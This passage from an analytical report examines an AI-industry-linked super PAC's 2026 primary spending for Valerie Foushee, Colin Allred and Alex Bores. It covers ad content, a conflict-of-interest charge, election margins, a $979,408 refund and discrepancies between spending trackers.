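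According to the March 2 figures, the committee supplied about two-thirds of the outside money for Foushee. Without it, outside spending for her would have been about $760,000, little more than a third of what Allam's supporters spent. The other large late contribution was $600,000 from Article One PAC. *AIPAC Donor-Tied Group Drops Six Figures for Foushee* (Moore, 2026) linked that PAC to Robert Granieri, a co-founder of the trading firm Jane Street and a major donor to the super PAC of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

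#### What the ads said

None of the pro-Foushee ads mentioned AI, according to *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026). They presented Foushee as an opponent of President Trump and of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Andrabi is communications director for Justice Democrats, which endorsed Allam, so he is not a neutral observer.

The anti-Trump message matched one on Valerie Foushee's website. The site had a "red box", a public page that a campaign uses to tell super PACs what to say without contacting them. It said Democratic primary voters needed "to see on TV" that Foushee was a consistent progressive who was fighting the Trump administration. The overlap doesn't prove illegal coordination, since anyone can read a red box and opposition to Trump is an obvious theme for a Democratic primary.

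Interest groups often advertise on subjects other than their own. In the same issue, The Downballot described an Illinois Senate ad in which Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, attacked a candidate without mentioning cryptocurrency. Still, the practice weakens the argument that contests between AI super PACs would draw voters' attention to AI, because a viewer in Durham could have seen the committee's ads many times without learning that AI policy was the reason for them.

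#### The conflict-of-interest charge

Dayen objected that two of the commission's three co-chairs were benefiting from ads that a leading AI company had partly paid for. The other was Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, for whom the network had bought about $300,000 of ads. Allam made a similar charge at a press conference in Apex, saying the industry had chosen the name Jobs and Democracy PAC because "they think we can't see right through it, but we do".

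The charge that Anthropic's corporate money created a conflict of interest is weaker than it looked in February, because the company had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. But money from the nonprofit's other donors could also create a conflict, since they too could have business before the commission, and the public has no way to check.

Foushee's campaign didn't respond to Dayen's request for comment. On its website, the committee gave only a general reason, that it supports "Democrats who put people before Big Tech".

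Foushee criticized Anthropic during the ad campaign. On February 26, three days after the $1 million purchase, she responded to reports that the company was weakening its safety commitments while the Pentagon pressed it over surveillance and autonomous weapons, calling them "deeply troubling" (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic*, 2026). The headline shows that her main target was the Pentagon, so the statement is weak evidence that she is independent of the company.

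#### Did the ads decide the result?

Foushee won by 1,171 votes out of 125,655, or 0.93 percentage points, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *March 03, 2026 Primary Election Results by Contest* (2026).

| Candidate | Election Day | Early, in person | All votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee | 27,622 | 33,015 | 61,776 | 49.2% |
| Nida Allam | 31,631 | 27,996 | 60,605 | 48.2% |
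| Mary Patterson | 1,803 | 1,416 | 3,274 | 2.6% |

The totals also include mail and provisional ballots. Allam first said she would seek a recount, which the narrow margin would have allowed, but she conceded the next day (Zhu, 2026, *Allam concedes tight NC-04 Democratic primary to Foushee*). The state board certified the result on March 25 (*State Board Certifies State and Local Primary Contests*, 2026).

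If 586 Foushee voters had chosen Allam instead, Allam would have won. That is fewer than one voter in 200, so the committee's $1.6 million of ads could plausibly have decided the race. Many other things could also have shifted that many votes, including Article One PAC's $600,000, the $2.1 million spent for Allam, or a local CBS station's decision to stop airing one of Foushee's own ads. The result doesn't show how much each of these mattered, because nobody knows how the district would have voted without the committee's ads.

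The timing of the votes doesn't show whether the ads helped Foushee either. Early voting ran from February 12 to 28, so some people voted before the committee's ads began. Foushee won the early in-person vote by 8 points and lost the Election Day vote by almost 7, although Election Day voters had had the most time to see the ads. If the ads had produced a late surge for her, one would expect the opposite. However, the two groups of voters may have differed from the start, and Allam might have won Election Day by more without the ads.

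The county results also don't show whether the advertising worked. Chapelboro, a local news site, reported that Allam won Durham County by less than in 2022, while Foushee's margin in Orange County, her political base, was about the same. Effective advertising could explain the shift in Durham, but so could Foushee's three years as the incumbent.

### Texas: Allred

The committee made two payments for Colin Allred, of $129,426 and $20,500, six days before the primary. Allred had given up his House seat to run for the Senate in 2024 and was running in Texas's 33rd district to return to the House. His opponents included Representative Julie Johnson, who had succeeded him in the neighboring 32nd.

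Foushee and Bores had prominent roles in AI policy, but the committee's reason for choosing Allred is less obvious. The form for independent expenditures requires a committee to report what a payment bought, but not why it favors the candidate.

No candidate won a majority in March, so the race went to a runoff on May 26. The committee spent another $249,750 on digital ads for Allred in May, which is in the second quarter. With the $149,926 from the first quarter, the total is $399,676, the figure Transformer shows for him.

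Allred evidently won the runoff, because End Citizens United (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, endorsed him for the seat on June 11. The endorsement was part of a program for candidates who work to end "dark money", political spending whose original donors are undisclosed. Most of the committee's first-quarter funds were dark money by that definition. Allred didn't control the committee's spending, though he could have disavowed it publicly.

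### New York: Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI models. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, began spending against him in December 2025. By February 13, four days before the committee's first ads for him, Think Big had reported spending roughly $1.4 million against him. Think Big's first-quarter total was about $2.3 million, nearly five times what the committee spent supporting him, although some of the listed payments may be duplicates.

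The committee's $467,985 was 3 percent of what it eventually spent on the race. A notice it filed on June 10 lists a running total of $3.9 million for Bores. Transformer puts the final total at $15.03 million, so the committee spent about $11 million in roughly the last two weeks.

Bores lost the June 23 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. According to Fortune, groups favoring AI safety spent a total of $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Neither side had spent heavily to support Lasher, who told the AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

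The side that spent more on ads lost one of the two North Carolina races and barely won the other.

### The $979,408 repayment and the closing cash

Nearly all of the committee's ad money went to Bryson Gillette, a firm in Santa Barbara, California. On March 31 the firm refunded $979,408, most likely for the roughly $1 million of canceled ads against Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. No other known cancellation that quarter was close to this amount.

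The ads would have put the two AI networks in direct conflict, because Think Big was supporting Jackson. It isn't clear why the committee dropped the ads.

The Illinois purchase may also explain why Public First PAC's $740,000 arrived on March 5, after North Carolina and Texas had voted. The committee had raised $2,825,000 by the end of February and spent $2,230,569 on ads for its three candidates. That left at most $594,431, apart from any small balance from 2025, so it needed the $740,000 to pay for $979,408 of advertising.

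If the repayment did cover the Illinois ads, the quarter's accounts look like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations | $3,565,000 |
| Repayment from Bryson Gillette | +$979,408 |
| Ads for Foushee, Bores and Allred | −$2,230,569 |
| Canceled ads | −$979,408 |
| Available before other costs | $1,334,431 |
| Closing cash reported by Axios | About $1,000,000 |
| Implied other costs | About $330,000 |

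The remaining $330,000 probably paid for staff, lawyers, polling and other running costs. Some of it could have gone to Illinois production costs or cancellation fees that the firm didn't refund. The $330,000 figure is rough because Axios rounded the closing balance.

The repayment therefore made up almost all of the closing cash. If Bryson Gillette had sent the money a day later, the committee would have reported a balance close to zero, making its finances look much weaker than they were.

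The canceled ads may also inflate the April report's total for independent expenditures. According to the August letter from Jobs and Democracy PAC, a refunded purchase stayed on Schedule E in the spring. If the canceled ads did too, the total would be about $3.21 million, 44 percent more than the committee spent on ads it kept.

### Why the trackers disagree

One tracker shows $2,950,436 in support for Foushee, while Transformer shows $1.62 million and Citation Needed $1.6 million. The highest figure exceeds the total of the notices by $1,337,778. Two payments, $337,778 on February 20 and $1,000,000 on February 23, add up to exactly that difference, so the tracker almost certainly counted both twice. This usually happens when a notice is amended and the tracker adds the new version without removing the original.

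The match also shows that the payment Transformer rounds to $1.00 million was almost certainly exactly $1,000,000. Transformer's total for Foushee is still a few thousand dollars higher than the total in the notices, perhaps because the committee disclosed a small cost only in its quarterly report.

The trackers also differ on how much the committee spent on Bores, with $13.2 million at Citation Needed and $15.03 million at Transformer. The committee's total spending is more consistent with the higher figure. By the end of September it had paid out $20.07 million, of which about $1.04 million came back as refunds and about $3.45 million went to ads in other races. Subtracting $15.03 million for Bores leaves roughly $550,000 for nine months of running costs, while subtracting $13.2 million leaves about $2.4 million, which is hard to reconcile with first-quarter running costs of about $330,000.

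Dates are less reliable than amounts. The FEC form has separate dates for when a committee paid for an ad and when the public first saw it, and these can be days apart. The June 10 notice lists both June 5 and June 9 for the same purchases of Bores ads. A tracker may use either date, so a payment's listed date doesn't show when voters could have learned of it. Late notices widen the gap between a payment's listed date and its disclosure. On February 27, Pellegrini de Paur and Bohl still put the committee's spending on Foushee at $280,000, although the trackers now date all $1.6 million to February 23 or earlier.
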